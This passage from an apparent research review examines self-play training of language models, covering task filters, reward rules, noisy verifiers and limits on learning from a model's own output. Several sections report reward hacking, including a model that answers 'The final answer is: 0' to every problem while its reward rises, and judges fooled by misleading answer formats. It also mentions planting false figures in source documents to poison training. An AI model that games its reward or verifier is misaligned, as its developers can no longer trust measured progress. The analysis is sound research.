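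The reward formula suggests another explanation. Suppose a program prints 42 and the responder predicts 40 every time. If the questioner's reward is based on the real output, the responder's success rate is zero and the questioner earns 1. If the reward is based on the questioner's own claimed output, and the questioner has also mistakenly claimed 40, the success rate is one and the questioner earns nothing. Using the real output therefore rewards the questioner for finding tasks on which the responder is consistently wrong, which are the tasks where an agreement reward does the most harm. This incentive can't cause collapse by itself, because it also exists with the filter, where accuracy still reached 0.67.

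The evidence for the paradox is thin. It comes from two single runs, whose speeds might differ by chance. In the toy language, the questioner with access to the truth reached a higher final accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

### Letting some faulty programs through

Pu and colleagues also varied how strict the filter was. Valid programs always entered the pool, and a program that failed the test entered with probability ε, which they set to seven values from 0 to 1. These runs used the agreement reward for the responder and the claimed output for the questioner.

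A leak of 5% produced the early warning described before: the gap between reward and accuracy widened while validation accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on new prediction tasks was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. The average over a broader set of tasks, some of them easier, did not show this collapse. At 40% it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that value only at 70%. A developer watching only the average might have concluded that the model had stopped improving, when it had lost the skill it was training on.

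The leak rate is not the share of faulty programs in the training data. That share also depends on how often the questioner writes valid programs. If a fraction v of its programs are valid, then

faulty share of new training data = ε(1 − v) ÷ (v + ε(1 − v))

If the filter lets through 20% of faulty programs, they make up 17% of the programs that pass when half of the questioner's programs are valid, and 64% when only a tenth are. These proportions of valid programs are invented, but they show how a constant leak rate can have a growing effect. Training on faulty programs can make the questioner write more of them, so more get through. A sudden collapse between leak rates of 20% and 40% fits this account, although the experiment tested no rates in between and included only one run at each.

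The researchers then tested whether a leak is safer once the model has had time to stabilise. They trained with the strict filter for 150 steps before setting ε to 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run's until step 400. By step 450 it had dropped to 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run. At step 500 it was 0.481, against 0.686.

This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. A 5% leak from the start left accuracy at 0.668 late in training, while the same leak introduced later lowered accuracy by 0.25 at step 450. Leaks may do more harm late in training. Alternatively, two runs with the same leak may differ by this much, in which case the 20% and 40% thresholds are also uncertain. Repeating each run three or four times would distinguish these explanations.

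Loosening the filter did not prevent a shortage of new tasks late in training. In the strict run, the share of the questioner's output that entered the pool fell to about 0.7%, or roughly one new task from the 128 outputs written per step. The share was no higher with leaks of up to 20%, and it rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage came from the narrow range of difficulty from which the responder could still learn. Admitting broken programs doesn't widen that range, and the strict filter had the best late accuracy on both validation measures.

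### Does every reward need a filter?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to prevent collapse and that no reward they tested is enough without a filter. The toy language limits the second claim. Its expressions combine two whole-number variables using fifteen operators. For example, ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) with x = 3 and y = 4 gives 15. An expression can't give random results or print the same result in two ways. The filter admits an expression only if it has a value for all 25 combinations of x and y from −2 to 2, which excludes most expressions that could divide by zero.

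Without that filter, the two runs that rewarded the responder for the real value stayed near the starting accuracy. The test had 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and neither run shows a clear change. The filtered runs reached 0.60 to 0.63, a modest gain given the same uncertainty. Pu and colleagues interpret the toy language as having a built-in filter. On that reading, the claim is that the system must somehow ensure its tasks have definite answers, which is more plausible than the claim that it needs a separate filter.

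A reward could have the same effect as a filter. Suppose the system ran each program twice and gave all sixteen answers a reward of zero whenever the outputs differed. Every reward in the group would equal the mean, so the responder would get no update from the task, just as if a filter had removed it. The experiment therefore shows the value of checking the program more than that of checking it at a particular point. Filtering early saves compute because the responder doesn't have to answer tasks that will be thrown away.

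The experiment also tests few rewards for the questioner. Both versions give the highest reward for a task that the responder never gets right, whereas Absolute Zero and SPELL give no reward for such a task. Absolute Zero also gives −1 for an invalid task. Either rule would make the random-number program much less rewarding, though SPELL's reward curve would still give the full reward for a program that simulates a coin toss.

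Filtering also can't be assumed to be enough in general. Shafayat and colleagues saw training with agreement rewards collapse on human-written competition problems, which have definite answers and would presumably pass any validity test. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps and penalized drift from the original model. Their filtered runs might have failed later, or voting may be safer for predicting program outputs than for competition mathematics.

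### Noisy marking on fixed tasks

Other researchers have measured how much faulty marking a model can tolerate when nobody changes the tasks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this using Youden's index:

J = share of right answers that the verifier accepts − share of wrong answers that it accepts

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. In their model of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

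change in p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If it is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If it is below zero, they take over. Noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change the end point, and J = 0.5 means that training takes roughly twice as long. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python problems with several levels of artificial noise, and validation accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

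SPELL's marking looks better when judged by the index J than by the share of rewards that go to wrong answers. With the invented error rates used earlier, J is 0.75 for the matching rule alone, 0.80 for the verifier alone, 0.72 for requiring both to accept an answer, and 0.84 for SPELL's lenient method, which requires only one of them to accept it. SPELL's method scores highest because it rejects so few right answers.

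But this assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers. A tenth of the wrong answers use a misleading format that it always accepts, and it rejects the rest. J is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Yet a misleading answer earns more on average than a right one, so training favours it. Once nine-tenths of the wrong answers are misleading, J has fallen to zero, although the verifier hasn't changed. Zhou's arithmetic judge started with J at about 0.31 and accepted 91% of wrong answers after training, so J had fallen to 0.09 at most. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates can change during training.

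Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the effect of noise more precisely. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, marking its programs with unit tests and inverting all the results for a problem at once with a set probability. Without noise, the average score on a separate set of problems rose from 0.487 before training to 0.890 late in training. With up to 20% noise, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890. It was 2.0 points lower at 30% noise and much lower from 40% upwards.

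The researchers repeated these runs three to six times. At 20% noise, the 95% interval for the difference ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The validation set had only 90 problems, so one point is about one problem. When the researchers applied 10% noise to individual answers or tests, the best scores fell to 0.864 and 0.854, compared with about 0.89 when the noise was shared by the whole group. One possible reason is that inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages but leaves the other nine groups in ten with the correct signal, whereas separate errors can scramble the ranking of answers within any group.

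In all these runs, the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no stable weakness to exploit. They also tried language models as judges, which do have such weaknesses. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score peaked early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers. These are single runs, but they suggest that a model's response to 20% random noise is a poor predictor of its response to a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

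Pu and colleagues use the index to argue that self-play tolerates less noise than training on fixed tasks. Their leaky filter accepts all valid programs and a share ε of invalid ones, so its index is 1 − ε. When ε was 40%, the index was 0.6, well above zero, but the model still collapsed. They attribute this to faulty tasks influencing the questioner, which then produces more of them.

That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Rad and colleagues apply the index to marking answers, while Pu and colleagues apply it to selecting tasks. The leak experiments also rewarded agreement, which can cause collapse by itself. A fairer test would record the tasks from a leaky run and train a new responder on them without a questioner. If that responder stayed stable, feedback through the questioner would be the likely cause of the collapse.

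### Removing questions that are too easy or too hard

When no interpreter can check a mathematics problem, a system needs another way to judge whether the problem is fit for training. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among the responder's own answers. The system starts with 500 competition problems and prompts the model to write more like them. The responder answers each new problem sixteen times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct.

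SeRL applies four filters to each new problem. It rejects a problem if its wording is too close to an existing one, if it contains words such as "graph" or "picture" that refer to something the model can't see, or if it has fewer than 3 or more than 150 words. The difficulty filter then keeps only problems on which the most common answer makes up between 20% and 80% of the sixteen answers, or 4 to 12 of them.

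The researchers removed each filter in turn from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's training. The table gives its accuracy on MATH-500 (competition problems), ASDiv (elementary word problems) and TabMWP (problems with tables):

| Version | MATH-500 | ASDiv | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.6 | 84.6 | 46.4 |
| All four filters | 52.6 | 89.0 | 70.6 |
| No length filter | 47.6 | 87.4 | 60.1 |
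| No keyword filter | 48.0 | 87.4 | 62.5 |
| No similarity filter | 48.8 | 87.3 | 64.6 |
| No difficulty filter | 11.6 | 1.5 | 10.2 |

Removing the difficulty filter caused accuracy to collapse far below the starting model's. The collapse came after about 100 steps, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to end every solution with "The final answer is: 0". In one example, it correctly converts the point (0, 3) to the polar coordinates (3, π/2), then gives 0 as its final answer.

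Fang and colleagues attribute this hack to problems that are too hard. The model has no consistent answer to them, and its votes are an unreliable training signal. The filter's lower limit on agreement removes these problems. But the upper limit may matter more for this hack, because a model that answers 0 to everything agrees with itself completely, which puts the problem above the limit, and the filter rejects it.

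The upper limit is especially important because SeRL uses Reinforce++, which compares each reward with the average of the whole batch. Suppose the responder is unanimous on half of the problems and split evenly on the others. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each unanimous answer gets an advantage of about +0.58. GRPO would give those answers no update, since it compares each answer only with others to the same problem. Without the upper limit, Reinforce++ keeps reinforcing answers that the responder already gives every time. SeRL's ablation removed both limits together, so it doesn't show which one prevents the hack.

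SeRL's filter kept training stable for six rounds. Each round covers 7,500 problems in batches of 16, or about 470 steps, so this is a much longer test than SPELL's seventy updates. After the sixth round, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.0, slightly below its level after three rounds but far from collapse.

Another experiment suggests that the generated problems were partly responsible for the collapse. The researchers trained the same model by majority vote on 7,500 human-written problems, for one round and without the module that writes and filters problems. It scored 49.8 on MATH-500, compared with 49.7 when trained on the true answers. The model could evidently learn from votes on well-written problems for several times as long as the unfiltered run took to collapse.

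SeRL's filter, like R-Zero's, can admit a question with two readings, because an even split between two answers falls near the middle of the permitted range. It can also admit a clear problem on which the model makes the same mistake half the time. The Python filter rejects most programs without a definite output, but it admits valid programs no matter how easy they are. A system could use both kinds of filter, since they reject different questions.

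### Rejecting questions that don't need the documents

A long-context system also has to ensure that its questions require reading the documents. The model may remember which country a famous bridge is in, and rewarding it for remembering doesn't teach it to use documents. SPELL's grounding filter rejects such questions before the responder writes its eight ordinary answers, so a rejected question uses little compute. The questioner receives a penalty of −0.5 for each one.

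When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score fell by 1.0 point, from 47.2 to 46.2. The pooled multi-hop score fell by 3.0 points, LongBench-V2 by 1.9 and Frames by 0.3, while DocMath rose by 1.2. This pattern is somewhat plausible, because multi-hop questions often concern well-known people and places, which the model may remember. It is unlikely to remember a figure from a company's accounts. However, the pooled multi-hop score fell in all of SPELL's questioner and verifier ablations, and a one-point change in a single run is weak evidence. The run without the filter still finished 8.0 points above the untrained model, so there is no sign that the filter prevents collapse.

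The ablation also doesn't separate the effect of filtering questions from the effect of penalizing them in the reward. If Yang and colleagues removed the whole mechanism, they removed both the rejection and the −0.5 penalty. To find out which part helps, they could do one run that keeps the penalty but still trains on the questions that fail the filter, and another that rejects those questions without a penalty.

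The test can reject good questions by accident. A responder that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time. If it gets one attempt, SPELL discards a quarter of such questions and penalises the questioner for them. For a question of ideal difficulty, this lowers the questioner's average reward from 1 to 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. Requiring several correct answers without the documents before rejecting a question would reduce this error. With two attempts, a guessing responder would be right both times only about 6% of the time.

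The grounding filter isn't well suited to preventing hallucinated questions, which the documents don't support, although Yang and colleagues write that it prevents them. If the questioner invents a revenue figure, the responder will fail to produce it without the documents, so the question passes. The responder will probably fail with the documents as well, and SPELL then drops the group because all its rewards are zero. That later step does more to catch invented answers than the grounding filter does.

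Neither step catches the ambiguous question about revenue growth, which needs the documents and has a success rate of one half. The nearest equivalent to running a program twice would be to have the model answer the question again with the questioner's documents, and admit the question only if the new answer matches the reference. The revenue question would pass about half the time, like the coin-toss program, or about one time in eight if three new answers all had to match. A mistake that the model makes every time would still pass. SPELL used a similar check when building the fixed training set from DeepSeek-R1's questions, but not in the self-play loop. Adding the check there would require one to three short answers on top of the 73 outputs that SPELL already generates for each question.

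## What still comes from outside the loop

Yang and colleagues write that SPELL improves a model "without external supervision", and Zhao and colleagues write that Absolute Zero learns "without relying on external data". *LongZero* (2026), which also trains models on long contexts, groups Absolute Zero and R-Zero together as methods that do away with ready-made questions. These descriptions are fair if supervision means questions and answers written by people. But all three systems use other things that come from outside the model:

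| Outside input | SPELL | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels during self-play | none | none | none |
| Human-written prompts and rules | ten templates, three task formats, a matching rule | prompts, a repetition penalty, limits on agreement | prompts, three task types, checks on each program |
| Source documents | 6,450 clusters | none | none |
| Program executor | none | none | Python |
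| Stronger model during training | none | none | none |

All three also start from a model pretrained on a vast amount of human text. Some starting models have also had instruction training with human labels, and SPELL's results suggest that those labels still matter. SPELL raised the average scores of three Qwen2.5 base models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, to 40.6, 51.7 and 52.1, slightly above the 38.2, 50.8 and 51.8 of the instruction-trained versions. But when the instruction-trained versions were also trained with SPELL, they reached 47.2, 57.8 and 59.5.

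The task formats also give the model outside information. SPELL's three task types closely match the kinds of question in its benchmarks, so the researchers told the model what kinds of question to practise, even though they didn't supply the questions.

### The argument that a closed loop must stall

Many researchers doubt that a model can keep improving on its own output. Their argument has four premises:

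1. Every question and answer in the training data comes from the model.
2. The model also judges the answers, so the judgments tend to repeat its mistakes.
3. Processing the model's own output can't add information about the world.
4. A model needs new information about the world to keep improving.

If all four premises hold, improvement has to stop. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue along these lines in *SPICE*. They add that a questioner and a responder with the same knowledge can't really challenge each other, so the questions become simpler and more repetitive. They also note that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote answers fell from 79% to 63% during training. This supports the second premise, although harder questions alone would also make the votes less accurate.

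The third premise is a mathematical result, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the facts about the world, M for the model and D for the data it generates. If D depends on W only through M, then

I(W; D) ≤ I(W; M)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A model updated on D still depends on W only through M, so it can't contain more information about W than before. If a model doesn't know what a company earned last year, it can't find out by asking itself.

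The fourth premise is much weaker, because information in this sense ignores the work needed to use it. The number 9,797 determines its prime factors, 97 and 101, so finding them adds no information, but it takes computation. Because multiplying is easier than factoring, a questioner can multiply two primes to create a factoring problem with a known answer. The responder can then become better at factoring without learning any new facts. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, since the rules of chess already determine which moves are best.

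The first two premises fail when the loop includes an executor or the rules of a game. Python's output doesn't repeat the model's mistakes. If the model gave the actual output a probability of 25%, seeing that output provides log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits of information that the model's own guess didn't. Absolute Zero can use Python's output to correct the responder on every task. But Python can't supply outside facts such as last year's earnings either.

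The argument holds against the idea that a model can learn new facts in a closed loop, and it is a serious warning for systems with no outside check, but it doesn't rule out better reasoning. SPELL is an intermediate case because its documents contain facts, but the model itself extracts the reference answers, and the matching rule only compares responses with those answers.

### Information that a model can learn

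In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) accept that a model can't create information in the usual sense by questioning itself. They ask instead how much of the generated data a model with limited resources can turn into reusable patterns.

Their definition treats learning as compression. To send someone a data set X, one could send a model P that predicts it, followed by whatever P fails to predict. The best choice, P*, makes the total message as short as possible:

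P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

Here |P| is the length of the model's description, and the search covers only models within a parameter budget C and a computation budget T. The length |P*| is the learnable information, also called epiplexity, and the second term is the information that still looks random.

A million fair coin flips contain almost no learnable information, because the best model is a short description of a fair coin, which leaves a million bits unpredictable. A million zeros also contain almost none, because a short description covers all of them. Useful data lie between these extremes, at a point that depends on C and T. Data that are effectively random for a small model can have learnable structure for a larger one.

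*Position* (2026), the researchers' slides on the paper, uses this idea to explain why questioners aim for a success rate of one half. Easier questions contain no new structure, and harder ones look like noise to the responder. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, although coin-toss questions are still an exception.

The paper proposes three changes to self-play:

- **Asymmetric co-evolution.** Writing and checking questions is often easier than answering them, so a weak questioner and verifier can train a stronger responder. The responder's progress then has to flow back to the other two roles. One way is to start with a good solution and write a question that it answers.
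- **Capacity growth.** As the data become richer, the model gets more parameters or more computation per answer. Otherwise it eventually can't represent the patterns in the data.
- **Proactive information seeking.** The questioner looks for outside material that addresses the responder's current failures, and writes tasks that require it.

The case for capacity growth is incomplete because a larger budget can either increase or decrease the learnable part of the total message length. The paper correctly notes that a larger budget can't increase the minimum total, since every smaller model remains available, but that total also includes the random part. In the paper's measurements, the learnable part rose with the size of the responder and then fell, which the researchers attribute to larger models memorising the data.

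The third proposal is easier to defend, though the paper treats SPICE inconsistently. It cites SPICE as evidence that documents help when used as context for new questions, but elsewhere criticises SPICE for drawing on a fixed collection, which it equates with fine-tuning on that collection.

To estimate learnable information, Liu, Qi and colleagues train a model on the generated data and add up how much its predictions improve:

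epiplexity ≈ sum over tokens of (loss when first seen − loss after training)

If a token's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5, its loss falls from 2 bits to 1, so the token contributes 1 bit. Memorising noise would also lower the loss, so the researchers use separate data to help choose when to stop training.

Two small experiments used Absolute Zero's programming tasks. In the first, questions from stronger models contained more learnable information, and tasks that required writing a program from its inputs and outputs contained much more than tasks that required predicting an output or reconstructing an input. In the second, the learnable information in the data fluctuated strongly during self-play training instead of rising. The responder got worse and the questions became less varied.

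This evidence is consistent with their diagnosis but doesn't test any of the three proposals. It also doesn't establish the "only" in the title, which would require showing that self-play never keeps improving without such a gain. A steady increase may also be unnecessary, since a model would still improve in every round if each one contained the same amount of structure that it hadn't yet learned. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable patterns aren't necessarily useful, so they recommend using it alongside accuracy.

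### A few thousand human examples

R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues built on R-Zero, adds a small amount of human data. They used 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web. Each questioner prompt contains zero to five of these examples. The responder trains on both human and generated questions, and the training gives more weight to the human ones.

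The table shows the average over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct without self-play.

| Version | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few slightly beat General-Reasoner with the larger model while using a twentieth of the human data, but remained 3.6 points behind with the smaller one.

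Only part of R-Few's lead over R-Zero comes from the human examples. R-Few also gives the questioner some supervised training in the output format and selects questions of medium difficulty during the responder's training. Removing either of these lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points, more than half of its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero on those tests. Comparing R-Few with 1% and 5% of the human data shows the effect of the human examples more clearly, because only the amount of data changes. The extra 9,300 examples added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

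The experiments don't include a run on the 11,600 human examples without self-play. Such a run would show how much the generated questions add beyond the human ones.

The effect on drift is clearer. R-Few's questions stayed stable in length and word variety, while R-Zero's did not. This may be because the examples keep pulling the questioner back towards ordinary questions. However, these measures don't show whether the answers are right. R-Few still marks generated questions by majority vote, and Yu, Liang and colleagues don't report how accurate those votes remained.

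Human examples also influence what the model learns. When the researchers took examples from a single subject, scores usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects. A developer could choose examples to direct self-play towards a particular field, which is harder with a system that picks its own topics.

### Questions drawn from documents

SPICE adds text that nobody has turned into questions. Its questioner reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question and answer based on it. The responder is the same model but, unlike SPELL's responder, it doesn't see the passage. A fixed program compares the responder's final answer with the questioner's, so the model doesn't judge its own answers.

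Liu, Jin and colleagues give an example based on a passage about the solar system. Early in training, the questioner asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage gives as 3,475 km. Much later, it described a moon of that size orbiting an alien planet at a distance of 374,000 km, and asked how far away a star as big as the Sun must be for the moon to cover it exactly. The answer, about 149.6 million km, is the passage's figure for the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The questioner could start from this reliable figure and work backwards, much as with the prime factors. However, the passage doesn't guarantee that the question leads to that figure, and SPICE doesn't check this separately.

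The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without the documents. Its average score on eleven tests rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with them and to 40.7 without them. The full system scored 44.9 in the main results, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret. But the gain was about 40% smaller without the documents, which is good evidence that they help. The model still improved without them, and the paper doesn't report a collapse, so these results don't support the claim that a closed loop can't improve a model.

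It is also unclear why the documents help, because they supply both more accurate answers and new topics, and the ablation removes both. One could separate the two effects by showing the questioner the documents but marking the answers by majority vote. The topics seem to matter. The mathematics average was 53.4 with mathematical documents alone and 44.4 with general documents alone. For general reasoning, it was 29.8 with mathematical documents and 37.0 with general ones.

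The rest of the design also matters. Replacing SPICE's reward for the questioner with Absolute Zero's lowered the overall score from 44.9 to 40.7, about as much as removing the documents did.

A stronger model can also supply the questions. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter questioner, the 4-billion-parameter responder scored 43.0 and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 45.6. SPICE scored higher with both, at 44.9 and 48.7, and even R-Zero beat the fixed questioner on the larger responder, at 46.3. A stronger questioner evidently doesn't help much if it doesn't adapt to the responder.

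### Self-play without any human text

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the largest outside input, the pretrained model, in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started two small models, a generator and a learner, with random parameters. The generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, an executor runs each program and returns a sequence of bytes, and the learner practises predicting the next byte. The language is universal, meaning it can in principle express any computation, and every program runs without errors.

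The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict. But a program can make any sequence harder by adding random bytes, so they looked for a reward based on what the learner can actually learn. In simplified form, their choice is

reward = |g · Δ|

where g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the new sequence and Δ is the change in the learner's parameters over the latter half of training so far. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point along the same line.

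Suppose the learner has only two parameters and Δ is (1, 0). A sequence with gradient (0.8, 0.1) gets a reward of 0.8, because it continues what the learner has been learning. A sequence the learner has already mastered might have gradient (0.01, 0) and get 0.01. Random bytes might have gradient (0.05, 0.9) and get 0.05, whereas a reward for difficulty would have favoured them because they are much harder to predict.

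The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more self-play. When the researchers sampled programs from a fixed distribution instead, progress was much slower. The generator found a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, with large values wrapped to fit in a byte) by round 512. Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find one.

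Data from later versions of the generator also contained more epiplexity and trained better models. Liu, Qi and colleagues looked for this steady gain in Absolute Zero's tasks and didn't find it. The reward may explain the difference, since it is closer to a measure of learning than a success rate is, but the two experiments also differ in most other ways.

These results are strong evidence against the fourth premise. The executor provides the correct consequences of each program, and the reward picks out the programs worth running. Neither provides facts about the world, but predictions of natural data still improved. The researchers describe the remaining limit with a formula for the loss:

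L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the model's size. D_c is the amount of contingent information, such as the vocabulary of English or the events of last year, and D_u is the amount of universal structure, such as repetition and nesting. E, A, B, C and the exponents are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the term with D_c stays fixed and the loss can't fall below it. The formula fits the general pattern, but the researchers didn't measure the two kinds of information separately.

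Even this system used some natural data indirectly. The researchers chose the learning rates and several other settings by measuring the loss on web text and DNA, and selected the reward after trying several alternatives at small scale. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the method works at the size of SPELL's models. A learner trained on sequences from hand-designed grammars did worse than the self-play learner on images, music and speech but better on text and code, so human knowledge about the target was still the more efficient input where it was available.

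### How reliable the inputs are

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and find that most work still concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. They report that training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own labels raised its score from 45.3 to 50.6 in three iterations, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. They suspect that errors in the labels had accumulated.

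Their own experiments support using some outside material. They had models write 1,000 questions with and without human examples, and measured variety with the Vendi score, which roughly counts the distinct kinds of question. Without examples, the most varied model, DeepSeek-V4, scored 12.0. Drawing on the whole set of 175 human examples gave 29.1, higher than the examples' own score of 20.0. Other ways of using the examples gave smaller gains. The experiment involved no training, so it shows only that examples broaden what a questioner writes at the start.

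They also tested nine judges on 150 cases where length, formatting or tone might mislead them. Without a rubric (a list of explicit criteria), the judges' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two responses. With one, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.84. The outside judge in SPELL's experiments, gpt-oss-120b, improved from 0.50 to 0.84. These results show that a capable outside judge can still need detailed human guidance on open-ended tasks. They don't measure the accuracy of SPELL's marking, because the cases were chosen to be misleading and comparing short answers is easier.

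Outside material can also introduce errors. If someone plants a false revenue figure in a document, SPELL's questioner may use it as the reference answer, and the responder will then be rewarded for repeating it. The verifier can't detect the error because it isn't given the documents. Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that a training loop may amplify such errors by replaying and rewarding them. They propose recording where each item came from and regularly rescoring a random sample, withholding the batch if the scores differ too much. They haven't tested these safeguards, and rescoring with a judge that makes the same mistakes wouldn't catch the errors.
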